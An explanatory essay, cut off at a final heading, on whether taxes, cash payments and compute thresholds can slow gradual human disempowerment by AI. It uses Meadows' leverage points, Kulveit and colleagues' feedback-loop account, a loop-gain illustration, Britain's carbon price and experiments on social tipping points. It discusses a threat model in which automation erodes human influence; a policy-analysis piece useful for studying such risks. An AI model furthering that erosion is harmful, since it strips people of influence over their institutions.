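# Taxes, cash transfers and compute thresholds as defences against human disempowerment by AI

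## What a parameter is, and why Meadows thought changing one rarely changes a system

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without any sudden takeover. Many of the proposed defences involve setting a number. A legislature can set a tax rate on automation, the size of a regular cash payment to every resident, or the amount of computing power above which an AI model's developer must obey a safety law. Much of the appeal of these defences is that governments routinely change such numbers and already have the offices and staff to do it.

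The best-known argument that such changes achieve little comes from outside AI research, in a 1999 essay by the American systems analyst Donella Meadows. The essay is about what she called leverage points, which are places in a complex system, such as a company, a city or an economy, where a small change has large effects throughout. She ranked twelve kinds of leverage point by their power and put numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards, last.

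### Stocks, flows and loops

Meadows explained her vocabulary with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, an amount that has built up over time. The tap supplies an inflow and the drain an outflow, and the level rises whenever more comes in than goes out. Even with the tap wide open, the level rises slowly because water takes time to accumulate. Money in a bank account and trees in a forest are stocks too. Stocks can also be intangible, like her example of trust in public officials, which corruption drains and the experience of competent government refills. Human influence over an economy or a state is another intangible stock.

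Somebody running a bath compares the water with the level they want, leaves the tap on until it reaches that level, and opens the drain for a while if it goes too high. Each of those responses is a balancing loop, a chain of causes in which a change sets off a response that opposes it. (Meadows used the engineers' term, negative feedback loop.) In a reinforcing loop, or positive feedback loop, a change leads to more of the same change. For example, a larger savings balance earns more interest, which makes the balance larger still. An unpaid debt grows in the same way, so "positive" here does not mean good.

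A parameter is a number in the system that somebody can change without changing how the parts connect. In the bathroom it might be the stiffness of the tap or the width of the drain, and in the savings account it is the interest rate. Among public policies, Meadows counted the minimum wage, air quality standards, annual limits on logging, and the levels of taxes and public spending. She also counted replacing one politician with another, because a successor who adjusts the same parameters, with the same information and rules, leaves the system's structure unchanged.

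A balancing loop works badly when its response lags too far behind the change it opposes. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so the water kept swinging between hot and cold as she adjusted it. She warned that in a system with a point of no return, a long enough delay leads to overshoot and collapse.

### Meadows' claim and her exception

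Meadows wrote that parameters take "probably 90, no 95, no 99 percent" of the attention people give to changing systems. The rising figure is a joking way to stress how much attention parameters get, not a count. An earlier version of the essay, Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to intervene in a system*, has "ninety-five percent".

Meadows claims that changing a parameter rarely changes how a system behaves. It seldom gets a stagnant system moving, steadies one that swings wildly, or slows one that is growing out of control. In her examples, caps on campaign contributions have not cleaned up politics, whatever level Congress set, and business cycles continue even though the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates. Los Angeles had decades of the strictest air pollution standards in the world, and its air became less dirty but not clean. She also says that Congress and the president spend most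 of their time fighting over the many numbers that govern taxes and spending, yet the United States government's debt kept growing whichever party won, only at different speeds.

Meadows was an experienced analyst, but these are assertions without data behind them. People in Los Angeles also benefit from breathing less dirty air, and Meadows accepted that parameters can matter a good deal in the short term and to whoever is "standing directly in the flow". But her test was whether the system behaves differently afterwards, and a city that keeps polluting its air at a lower rate fails it. In AI policy, a cash payment might likewise do a household a great deal of good and still leave the long-run course of human influence unchanged.

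She added what she called a big caveat, that a parameter gains leverage once it moves into "ranges that kick off one of the items higher on this list". A tax, a payment or a legal cutoff could plausibly change higher items such as the strength of balancing loops, the gain of reinforcing loops, and the system's rules and goals. Loop gain is how much further change one unit of change causes after going round the loop once. Birth rates are one of her examples of a parameter that controls it. If births slightly exceed deaths, a population grows, and the larger population has more children; if births fall slightly short, it shrinks. The value at which growth turns into decline is a threshold, a parameter value at which the system's behaviour changes in kind and not only in degree.

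Meadows uses interest rates on both sides of her argument. Officials fiddle with them and business cycles continue, yet they also control the gain of a reinforcing loop. Both can be true because the same number can have little effect across most of its range and a decisive effect in one part of it, and a central bank may spend years where changes do little. Her claim therefore depends on how often numbers are near critical values. She thought this was much rarer than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay far from such values. She repeated a friend's story about a landlord who laboured to calculate the one fair rent, until an adviser pointed out that a wide range of rents would suit both landlord and tenant. Within such a range, calculating the exact figure is hardly worth the effort.

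Meadows's reason for expecting critical values to be rare is weaker when a system is new. Nobody designed the present division of work between people and AI to avoid such values, and it has not existed long enough to have evolved away from them. Meadows would probably not have minded this objection. She first drafted the list on a flip chart, out of irritation at a meeting about world trade rules, and called it "not exactly tightly reasoned" and the longer version a work in progress. The list distils decades of modelling by many people, but it is still a rule of thumb that one can only test case by case.

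The nearest thing to a count of which interventions get attention comes from environmental research. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, 2020) sorted 301 empirical papers on food and energy systems by the kind of intervention each one studied or proposed. Parameters made up 41 percent of the classifications and feedback loops 17 percent. Another 37 percent concerned the design of the system, meaning its rules, its flows of information and who holds power in it, and 5 percent concerned its goals and outlook. The parameter category included physical structure and the size of buffers as well as taxes and standards, so parameters in Meadows' narrower sense must account for less than 41 percent. Much of the design category consisted of proposals to produce more knowledge, which the reviewers attributed to a natural bias among scientists. The review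 covers research rather than legislation, and does not cover AI. Within those limits, it supports a modest version of Meadows' complaint, that parameters get more attention than any other kind of intervention, though less than half of the total.

### How human influence could drain away

Applying this to AI requires an account of the feedback loops involved. The fullest is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five co-authors. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly deliver what people want, although nothing in their nature guarantees it. Deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy explain part of this, but the paper argues that these systems' dependence on people may explain more. They have always needed human labour and thought, so they could stray only so far from human needs before they broke down.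 This effect is easy to miss because nobody has seen these systems run without people.

Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of gross domestic product in the United States, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives producers a reason to supply it. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and they lose influence as customers. Strikes also become less effective once employers can use machines instead. Competition then pushes firms to hand more decisions to AI, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not. The law adds to this pressure, since employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while users of AI face few equivalents. Expectations create a reinforcing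 loop as well. When a task looks likely to go to machines, people stop training for it and firms stop investing in their skills, which makes the replacement more likely.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and give them political rights. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens and can act more independently of them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. Automating the police and the army would remove people who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but voters would have less to decide if politicians came to rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones.

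The argument about culture uses ideas from the study of evolution. Ideas and customs have so far needed human minds to survive, and customs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. AI systems that write, select and eventually consume cultural material would remove this limit. People might enjoy a richer supply of songs, stories and companionship than ever while having less say over how culture changes.

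In Meadows' terms, most of what people stand to lose here is a set of balancing loops, which push governments and firms back towards what people want. A government that neglects its workers loses revenue, and a firm that mistreats its staff faces a walkout. AI weakens these loops, and the links between the three systems then add reinforcing ones. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules and attitudes that favour further automation, which makes them richer. Kulveit and colleagues reject the idea that one healthy system will hold the others in check, because a state's power over markets can serve people or harm them, and so can the influence of money on politics. Fixing a problem in one system may only move it to another. If government payments replace wages, for example, people are left dependent on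 the government's goodwill.

Later work disagrees about where the process starts. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the three systems decaying together, each making the others worse. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, where people form the values that shape politics. Politics then shapes economic regulation, and lax regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which alters culture again. The paper presents the damage that social media algorithms have done to politics as proof that this process has begun, but the work it cites dates from 2014, too early to document most of that damage. The starting point still matters for policy, because a tax on automation acts on the economic link and would come late if the trouble starts in culture.

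Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue that AI generates, both to move resources to people and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They also propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own or trade, and cultural norms against excessive autonomy for AI. They doubt that any of these measures would last, and think that limits on AI influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". Each measure gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. If one country restrains AI alone, the most powerful economies may also end up belonging to the states whose people have the least say. A stopgap can still be worth having as a step towards something more durable, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures, or AI delegates that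 faithfully argue for a person's interests. But they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping human disempowerment.

The paper presents taxes on AI profits both as a remedy, because the money can support people, and as a danger, because a government that relies on that money has less need of its citizens. It does not resolve this conflict. Which effect is stronger would depend on who controls the revenue, and a tax rate alone does not determine that.

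### Resistance as a balancing loop

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences objects to the mechanism described by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In their scenarios, he argues, every feedback loop makes the danger worse and none slows it. Society moves towards catastrophe almost unopposed, as though people would watch it happen without interpreting it or organising against it.

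Jedlička has plenty of historical counterexamples. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America bargained and struck over AI in 2023. The people whose work AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than hand weavers were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom tend to fight to restore it. Jedlička expects the European Union, which has long regulated markets and protected workers, to absorb the shock differently from the United States or China, and so doubts that disempowerment would be the "global and permanent" outcome that Kulveit's team describes. The "social singularity" of the title is a political rupture that the expectation of powerful AI might provoke before the technology arrives, and that could then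 redirect the technology.

Jedlička goes too far in charging Kulveit and colleagues with forgetting balancing loops. They discuss many, including elections, strikes, consumer choice, the threat of revolt and soldiers who disobey, and they argue that AI weakens them. But Jedlička is right that they say very little about opposition that AI itself would provoke. They deal with revolution mainly by assuming that automated surveillance and policing would suppress it, and they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be or how soon it would come.

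Jedlička is also more confident in the critique than the evidence warrants. Jedlička writes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present-day protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. A failed uprising can entrench the order it attacked. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest interrupted them, and warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they did so in the past.

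Kulveit's team does not appear to have replied in print, but Kulveit's post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* had addressed a related objection in February 2025. People who hear that automation will take away workers' economic power tend to reply that the state will redistribute. When told that the state may stop responding to citizens, they appeal to democratic culture, and when told that culture may drift, they return to the economy or the state. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but Kulveit thinks they fail together because the declining need for people undermines all three systems at once. That answers anyone who expects the institutions to rescue each other, but only partly answers Jedlička, who relies on organised people. Strikes, the most familiar form of organised pressure, work while employers still need the strikers, so by Kulveit's reasoning they become less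 effective as automation advances. Voting and public protest depend less directly on people's usefulness at work and might stay effective for longer.

Both positions are compatible with a strong reaction that has limited time to act. Meadows' point about delay matters here because people have to notice a loss before they can resist it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative scenario set around 2049, describes governments that spend heavily on relief for whichever sector has visibly collapsed but do not respond to the slow decline in people's economic role. The paper has no data on how governments behave, but it identifies one way the resistance Jedlička expects could come too late.

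### What a small change in loop gain can do

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in the argument over feedback. Suppose people lose one percentage point of their influence over society, and suppose that each point they lose causes g further points of loss after the effects have gone once round the loop. The first point causes g points, those cause g × g, and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

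When g is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum settles at 1/(1 − g). When g is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, so in practice the loss continues until no influence remains. A policy that reduces g slightly therefore has very different effects depending on where g starts.

| g before the policy | g after the policy | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 points | 1.7 points |
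| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 1.02 | 0.98 | no limit | 50 points |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | no limit | no limit |

When the parameter is 0.5, cutting it by 0.1 hardly matters. At 0.9, the same cut halves the damage. A cut from 1.02 to 0.98 is less than half as large, but it turns a runaway loss into a bounded one. At 1.5, the cut delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it. Meadows' general claim that changing a parameter rarely changes a system fits the top and bottom rows, and her exception fits the third.

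A tax would change g indirectly, by acting on one link in the loop, because g is the product of the links. Suppose each point of economic influence people lose costs them 1.2 points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them 0.85 points of economic influence. Then g is 1.02. If a law weakened only the first link from 1.2 to 1.15, perhaps by limiting what companies can spend on lobbying, g would fall to just below 0.98.

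A bounded loss can still be large. With a gain of 0.98, a shock of one point eventually removes 50 of the 100 points, and a second shock of the same size would remove the rest. It would also be hard to tell early on whether the gain was above or below 1. After ten rounds, the loop with a gain of 1.02 has removed about 12 points and the loop with a gain of 0.98 about 10, a difference that no plausible measurement of human influence could detect. By the fifty-fifth round, the first has removed all 100 points and the second about 34.

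Jedlička's objection can be added to this sum as b, the number of points resistance wins back for every point lost. The net gain is then g − b, and a fairly modest b could keep it below 1. Kulveit would answer that b shrinks as society comes to need people less. The formula leaves out both that change and delay.

This is an illustration. Nobody has measured g, or shown that a single number could describe losses as different as a lower wage and a weaker vote. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question, and their suggested measures of AI's share in the economy and in decisions are still proposals. The calculation can't be used to estimate how close g is to 1 in the real world. It does show that a system in which numbers rarely matter can still have one that matters enormously.

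### Three questions to ask of a number

A reader who takes both Meadows' claim and her exception seriously can test a tax rate, a payment or a cutoff with three questions.

1. Which feedback loop does the number act on?
2. How far is it from a threshold?
3. What pushes it back?

Officials have already used something close to the question about loops. The OECD's *Methodological note policy categorisation from a systems lens* combines Meadows' list with diagrams of causes and effects to assess whether a policy strengthens a loop, weakens it, or changes which loop dominates. A tax on AI revenue might slow the loop from profit to automation and back. A cash payment supports people as consumers, but one would have to find out whether it also supports them as voters. Some numbers may not act on any loop. For example, a law that requires a company to file a report once its model passes a certain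 size changes little if nobody acts on the report.

Judging how far a parameter is from a threshold requires knowing how behaviour changes as the parameter changes. For a tax on machines, an obvious candidate for the threshold is the rate at which a machine and a person cost the same for the same task, since a firm may switch between them there. A legal cutoff, the number in a statute that decides who is covered, is not necessarily a threshold, because the behaviour of firms or voters may change at that value, at another value or not at all. Thresholds in social conventions can also be hard to locate, because a committed minority may have no visible effect until it reaches a certain size.

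Balancing loops that work against the policy are the most common explanation for why a number gets pushed back. Dorninger and colleagues point to the rebound effect in energy use, where more efficient equipment makes energy services cheaper, so people use more of them and part of the saving disappears. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate authority to AI regardless of the law's intent if the profit is large enough, and countries to avoid restraints that their rivals do not share. Even when nobody resists a policy, inflation reduces the real value of a payment fixed in dollars, and progress in computing can make a compute threshold outdated within a few years of its adoption.

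## Britain's carbon price and the end of coal power

In April 2013 the British government began charging power stations about £5 per tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and by April 2015 it had raised the charge to £18. Coal supplied 40 percent of the United Kingdom's electricity in 2012 and 7 percent in 2017. The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed in 2024, according to GB News' *Labour scraps 'not fit for purpose' carbon tax on electricity generation*. This is one of the clearest examples of Meadows' exception, in which a parameter enters a range where the system starts to behave differently. However, other factors also contributed a good deal to coal's decline.

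Power stations across the European Union already had to buy permits for their emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System, which caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits. Permits were cheap and Britain had legally binding climate targets, so the government designed the new tax, called Carbon Price Support, as a top-up. Together, the permit price and the tax were supposed to follow a rising floor, which the Climate Change Committee's *The Budget freeze in Carbon Price Support* puts at £32 a tonne in 2020 and £75 in 2030. *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* (Leroutier, 2021) lists the tax's annual rates as £4.96, £9.55, £18.08 and then £18. The government capped the tax at £18 in 2014, after businesses complained that higher electricity prices would make them less competitive. EU permits cost around £4 at the time, so the carbon price that helped to end coal power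 was much lower than ministers had planned.

### How a tax reverses a cost order

Electricity is hard to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The market calls on power stations in order of running cost, cheapest first, until it has enough. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost very little to run and go first, which leaves coal and gas to compete for the rest. For either fuel,

running cost = fuel price ÷ efficiency + emissions per megawatt-hour × carbon price

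*How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?* (Abrell, Kosch and Rausch, 2021) reports that the average British coal plant turned 38 percent of the heat in its fuel into electricity and emitted 0.89 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The average gas plant turned 51 percent into electricity and emitted 0.40 tonnes. A tax of £18 per tonne therefore added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas, making gas roughly £9 cheaper relative to coal than before.

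Whether £9 matters depends on how far apart the two costs were to begin with. Setting them equal gives a switching price, the carbon price at which gas becomes as cheap to run as coal:

switching price = (fuel cost of gas power − fuel cost of coal power) ÷ (0.89 − 0.40)

The table shows the results of this formula in euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, using the average fuel prices that Abrell and colleagues report for each year.

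| Year | Switching price | EU permit price | EU permit price plus UK tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 2012 | 42 | 7 | 7 |
| 2013 | 60 | 5 | 11 |
| 2014 | 39 | 6 | 18 |
| 2015 | 39 | 7 | 32 |
| 2016 | 14 | 5 | 27 |

The first rate of the tax was far below the threshold at which gas became cheaper than coal. By 2016 the carbon price was well above it, but the threshold had fallen by more than the tax had risen, because the price of gas almost halved between 2013 and 2016 while coal prices changed little. At 2013 fuel prices, even the full £18 would have left the average coal plant well below the average gas plant in cost. At 2016 fuel prices with no tax, coal would still have been cheaper by about €4 per megawatt-hour.

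These are averages, and the best gas plants overtook the worst coal plants well before the average ones changed places. The order could also change back, as the row for 2009 shows. Gas was cheap that year and generated nearly twice as much power as coal, but by 2012 coal was ahead again.

Abrell and colleagues found the same dependence on fuel prices when they simulated different tax rates. In some market conditions, a tax of €20 a tonne cut emissions more than a tax of €40 in others. The tax cut emissions most when coal cost about 60 percent as much as gas for the same heat, because coal and gas plants then cost nearly the same to run and there was still plenty of coal power to displace. When gas was much more expensive relative to coal, a moderate tax could not close the gap in running costs, and when gas was much cheaper, coal had already lost most of its market.

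### From lost hours to demolished plants

In *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals* (2021), Simon Sharpe, then at University College London and the British government's Cabinet Office, and Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter treat this reversal as the first of two tipping points. They date it to late 2015 and find that the carbon price stayed above the switching price until 2018. Across the EU, the same conditions held for only a few months in 2017. A rise in gas prices could have undone the reversal at any time.

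The second change, the closure of coal plants, was much harder to undo, because a demolished plant cannot reopen when coal gets cheaper. An owner has to pay for staff, maintenance and a grid connection however little a plant runs, so one who sells fewer hours of power soon has trouble covering those costs. The energy analyst Peter Atherton, whom Sharpe and Lenton quote, said in April 2016 that the higher tax had taken coal from "barely profitable to loss-making". Longannet in Scotland, the largest coal plant on Abrell and colleagues' list, closed in March 2016, and its owner blamed carbon taxes and high charges for using the grid. Rugeley in Staffordshire closed in June. Britain's coal capacity fell from 24.5 gigawatts in 2012 to 13.8 in 2016.

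Sharpe and Lenton define a tipping point as a place where reinforcing loops take over, but the events they describe in Britain look more like a ratchet. Higher costs led coal plants to run for fewer hours, which led to losses and then demolition. One closure didn't cause the next, and may even have helped the remaining coal plants by removing a competitor. The reinforcing loops in their account are mostly elsewhere. For example, each doubling of the world's solar capacity cuts the cost of solar power by 28 percent, which encourages more building. They also suggest that success at home gave Britain the confidence to launch an international alliance against coal power in 2017, and that the alliance may now be discouraging investors. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. The British case does show that a parameter can have a permanent effect without a reinforcing loop, provided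 it stays past the threshold long enough for somebody to do something irreversible, such as demolishing a plant.

### How much the tax contributed

Every large power station in Britain paid the tax, which left no similar untaxed British plants for comparison. Leroutier therefore built a "synthetic" United Kingdom, a weighted average of other EU countries chosen to resemble the real one before 2013. Ireland made up 49 percent of it and Slovakia 26 percent, with smaller shares for the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic. Emissions per person in the two matched closely from 2005 to 2012 and then diverged. Between 2013 and 2017 the tax reduced British power emissions by an average of 20.5 to 26 percent a year, depending on how much of the fall is attributed to other policies and spillovers. By 2017 real emissions were half those of the synthetic country.

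Several checks support this estimate. When Leroutier reran the analysis as if the tax had started in 2010, no gap appeared, and dropping any one country from the mix made little difference. Leroutier also ran the analysis on 13 other countries as if each had introduced the tax, and none departed from its synthetic version as sharply as Britain did. The chance of Britain ranking first at random is one in 14, or about 7 percent. That misses the usual 5 percent standard, but it is the lowest figure the test can produce with 14 countries.

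Abrell and colleagues estimated the tax's effect without using other countries as a comparison. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2009 to 2016 to predict each British plant's hourly output from demand, temperature, available capacity and the relative cost of coal and gas. They then compared the model's predictions with the tax in place and with the tax set to zero. By their estimate, the tax replaced 46 terawatt-hours of coal power with gas between 2013 and 2016, about 15 percent of coal output, and cut emissions by around 6 percent.

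The two results differ mainly because they treat plant closures differently. Over the same four years, Leroutier's method gives a cut of 100 to 120 million tonnes and Abrell and colleagues' gives 26 million. Abrell and colleagues assume that the tax closed no plants, so they call their figure a lower bound. Leroutier attributes only 14.5 million tonnes in that period to plants that stayed open. If the tax did cause the closures, its effect was about four times as large as Abrell and colleagues' figure.

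### Other explanations for coal's decline

Cheap gas is the most serious alternative explanation for coal's decline. Abrell and colleagues' figures imply that British coal output would have fallen by well over half between 2013 and 2016 without the tax, if the same plants had closed anyway. But gas also became cheaper for Britain's neighbours, and the synthetic country used for comparison did not abandon coal. Cheap gas narrowed the cost gap between gas and coal power, and the tax made gas power the cheaper of the two sooner and for longer than gas prices alone would have.

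EU pollution rules make it harder to tell how far the tax caused plants to close. Under the Large Combustion Plant Directive, owners who did not want to fit cleaner equipment could opt out if they ran the plant for at most 20,000 hours from 2008 and closed it by the end of 2015. Britain had more opted-out capacity per person than any other member state. Leroutier allowed for this by giving the synthetic country a similar amount of emissions from such plants. The British plants shut on time or early, while many elsewhere ran past the deadline. Leroutier attributes this difference to the tax, and it accounts for over a third of the tax's estimated effect.

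The least secure part of the estimate is the reduction attributed to the closure of three big coal plants, Kingsnorth, Didcot and Cockenzie. They closed between December 2012 and March 2013, before anyone had paid the tax. Leroutier suggests that their owners may have used up their permitted hours early to avoid it, but the directive would have closed the plants by 2015 regardless. Excluding these plants, Leroutier's breakdown still leaves a reduction of about 95 million tonnes for 2013 to 2017, split fairly evenly between other closures and plants that stayed open.

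Between 2013 and 2016, average coal output fell by almost 10 gigawatts and average gas output rose by 5, so gas replaced about half of the lost coal power. Renewables, imports and lower demand account for the rest. They reduced the total demand for power from coal and gas, and the relative costs of the two fuels determined which one lost sales. The government also subsidised the conversion of some coal plants to burn wood and other biomass. Excluding these conversions lowers Leroutier's upper estimate from 26 to 22.5 percent.

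The EU carbon price cannot explain why Britain diverged from countries that paid the same price. But when British plants needed fewer permits, plants elsewhere could buy them and emit more under the same cap, offsetting some of Britain's cuts. Britain also imported more electricity, some of it from fossil-fuelled plants abroad. Leroutier calculates that these two effects could have distorted the comparison by about 11 percent at most, if plants elsewhere used every permit the British ones gave up. The real distortion was probably smaller, because the market had so many spare permits that firms were saving them for later. This calculation concerns only the accuracy of the British estimate. Leroutier leaves open how much of Britain's emissions cuts other countries eventually cancelled out.

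### Why such a small number was enough

In 2016, the first full calendar year at the £18 rate, falling gas prices brought the running costs of coal and gas power close together. If the gap had been much larger, even a much higher tax would have failed, which is why the break-even rate matters so much for any tax on AI. Britain also had spare gas capacity. In 2012 it had about 30 gigawatts and used less than a third of it on average, so generation could shift from coal to gas without anyone building new plants.

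Abrell and colleagues' data include only 15 coal plants, so a few owners' decisions could transform the whole industry. The tax was also easy to collect and hard to avoid. Officials could tax the fuel each station burned according to its carbon content, and operators already had to report verified emissions under the EU scheme. Moving production abroad was difficult because Britain had few cables to other countries' grids. Leroutier counts this isolation among the main reasons the tax succeeded, along with the scope for switching fuels and conditions that discouraged investment in new high-emission plants.

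Successive governments also renewed the £18 charge, although industry pressure stopped it from rising, as Carbon Brief's *Budget 2018* (2018) and S&P Global's *UK budget* (2020) record. An owner deciding whether to close a loss-making coal plant therefore had little reason to expect relief. Inflation still eroded the charge because it wasn't tied to prices or emissions, whereas Switzerland's carbon levy rose automatically when emissions missed a target.

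In April 2026 the government announced that it would abolish the tax from April 2028. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament in a written statement that the tax "has done its job" (Tomlinson, 2026). The repeal will not show whether coal would have stayed away without any carbon price, because permits in Britain's own trading scheme, which replaced the EU's in 2021, cost about £49 a tonne at the time of the announcement, more than the permit and the tax together cost in 2016. There are also no coal plants left to benefit from the repeal.

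## Experiments on how large a minority must be to overturn a convention

People follow conventions such as shaking hands or queuing largely because others do, whereas the owner of a British coal plant compared two costs and hardly considered what other owners did. Each person who stops following a convention gives everyone else slightly less reason to continue. This reinforcing loop can spread a small change through a whole population, but the change can also die out after one step. Researchers have studied what determines which happens, first with arithmetic, then with paid volunteers and recently with AI models. Some of people's influence over AI also depends on conventions, such as the expectation that a person will sign off an important decision.

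### Granovetter's riot

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

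If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose personal threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting in round t. Then

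r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a more natural crowd, whose thresholds form a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, the riot stops at about six people or fewer. Once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, the riot jumps to nearly 100. The average is still 25, so a survey of average opinion would miss the difference entirely.

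Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. In a perfectly representative crowd of 100, everyone would riot. But if crowds of 100 gather at random, Granovetter calculated that 37 percent of them contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody willing to be second. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

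### The power of a committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Members earned nothing extra for agreeing as a whole group, but every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers, whom the others could not identify, then all began typing the same new name and never switched from it.

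In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the total and failed to overturn the convention. By the end, only 6 percent of the ordinary participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and each time they won over most of the group. In one pair of groups, the group where they succeeded had just one more confederate than the group where they failed.

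Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a group can overturn the convention of the other three quarters. In the model, people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 or so encounters. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, a person will by chance meet it at least seven times out of 12 about 1.4 percent of the time, and exactly six times about 4 percent of the time. Some of those people switch, which makes the new name more common and such runs more likely. With 21 percent of the group committed to the new name, this process stalls when about 23 percent are using it, but with 25 percent committed it never stalls. In the researchers' simulations of large groups, the tipping point was 24.2 percent.

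The 25 percent figure depends on the model's parameters. Centola and colleagues found that overturning a convention takes a minority of about 40 percent if people remember 100 encounters, but not much above 10 percent if they remember four. If matching on the new name earns twice as much as matching on the old one, a committed minority of less than 10 percent is enough. The researchers say they do not expect 25 percent to be universal. The experiment had only ten groups, none with a committed minority between 21 and 25 percent, so it is better evidence that a sharp tipping point exists than of exactly where it lies.

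### Norms that nearly everyone wants to drop

Participants in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another, so Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, differed by giving participants a reason to prefer one option. They put 1,020 students in California into 54 groups, most with 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over the rounds, a growing number would have earned more from green, and all the participants knew this. But two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was heavier for the one who chose the less common colour.

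The incentives give a formula for the tipping threshold. Let b be what a person gains by choosing green, p the maximum penalty and q the share of others choosing green. Choosing green risks a clash with the 1 − q who choose blue, and choosing blue risks a clash with the q who choose green. On average, green therefore costs an extra p × (1 − 2q) in penalties. It becomes worthwhile when b exceeds that cost, which happens when q passes

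tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

For a group to switch to green, some people must choose it before it is profitable. Andreoni and colleagues assumed that some would do so in the hope of speeding up the change. Using simulations, they predicted that enough people would do this if the tipping threshold was below about 35 percent, and that above it the group would keep the old convention. The table shows what happened in the nine versions of the experiment, each with six groups.

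| Version | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 |

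The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. According to the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the share choosing green in the baseline groups never passed 20 percent, even when almost everyone would have been better off with it. Participants who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, even those who wanted green, apparently to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

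The results in the lower half of the table are evidence that incentives alone do not determine whether a group abandons a convention. A poll changed nobody's pay, yet it led five groups out of six to abandon the convention, because people learned that others wanted to move too. (The VoxEU column reports ten successes for the poll and the public information combined, while the earlier working paper reports nine.) Faster feedback hardly helped, and it discouraged would-be leaders from trying, because they quickly saw that nobody was following them.

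### How the same pressure switches sides

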